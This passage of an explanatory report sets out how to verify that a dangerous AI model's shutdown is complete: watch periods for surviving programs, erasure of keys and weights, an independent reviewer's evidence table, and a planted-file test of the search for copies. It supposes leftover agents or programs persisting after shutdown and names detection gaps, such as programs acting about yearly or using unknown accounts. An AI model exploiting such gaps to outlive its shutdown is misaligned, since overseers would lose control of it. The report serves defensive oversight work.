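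The length of this watch period depends on how often a surviving program would act. A forgotten nightly job shows up within a day and a monthly one within 31 days. If a program acts at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance that it does nothing for *W* days is e^(−*W*/*m*).

| Average time between attempts | Chance of silence for 30 days | Chance of silence for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
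| 7 days | 1.4% | 0.0003% |
| 30 days | 37% | 5% |
| 90 days | 72% | 37% |
| 365 days | 92% | 78% |

The 90-day hold is long enough to expose nearly any program that acts weekly and most that act monthly, but a program that acts about once a year would probably escape notice. Keeping the records costs little, so the services should continue recording after the operators have destroyed the weights. But the records won't show a program that uses an account nobody knows about.

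### Evidence for the reviewer

A reviewer other than the operators should decide whether the shutdown is complete. Lu wants the criteria and records for this check protected from both the agents and the software that carried out the shutdown. The result confirms only the conditions the reviewer checked, and a later change to the system requires a new check.

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which checks that the erasure technique finished properly, from validation, which checks that the data is gone. If a machine degausses a flash drive without reporting an error, the drive passes verification but should fail validation, because the data is still there. Their draft says that companies don't need to read back samples from erased drives unless their own rules require it. For a dangerous model, the rules should require it, even though reading a drive through its normal connection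 can't reveal data in its hidden areas.

Chandramouli and Hibbard also recommend a signed certificate for each device, listing its serial number, the method and tool used, and the names of the people who checked it. The certificates alone can't show whether a device was missed, so the company also needs to keep records of each device from its arrival. The reviewer can then look for devices that once held the weights but have no certificate.

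The reviewer can also test the search. Before the operators begin looking for copies, the reviewer plants 20 harmless files, similar in size and format to the weights, in places where copies tend to accumulate. If the operators find 18 of them, their search finds about 90 percent of the copies. If they also found 45 real copies, there are probably about 50 in total, and they should look for the other five. This estimate is rough, and it is too low if the real copies are harder to find than the planted files.

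Before anyone declares the shutdown complete, the reviewer should demand the following evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason to withhold approval |
|---|---|---|
| The key is gone | Each key device fails to decrypt a test file that the company encrypted earlier with the same key | Nobody can account for a backup of the key |
| No unencrypted copy remains | Certificates for every device that held one, matched against purchase and access records | A device is missing, or the search missed many of the dummy files |
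| All instances have ended | Power readings from a separate meter, and a check of processes on machines that stayed on | A machine is silent and nobody has cut its power |
| Delegated and scheduled work has ended | The inventory, compared with the logs of outside services | A job's state is unknown |
| Access is closed | Failed tests of the old credentials, and 90 days of records without an unexplained attempt | A service kept no record of refused attempts |
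| The weights never left | Traffic totals, and records of everyone who could reach the drives | There is a gap in the records, or the company published the weights |

An auditor under the AI Kill Switch Act would need only the middle three rows of the table to verify a stop, because the bill requires the company to keep the weights.

While approval is withheld, the company may not describe the shutdown as complete, but the destruction isn't delayed and follows the rules for day 90. The reviewer's statement should give the number of copies destroyed, the dates of the checks and every item whose state is still unknown. If another copy turns up later, the company withdraws the statement, erases the copy and finds out why the inventory omitted it.
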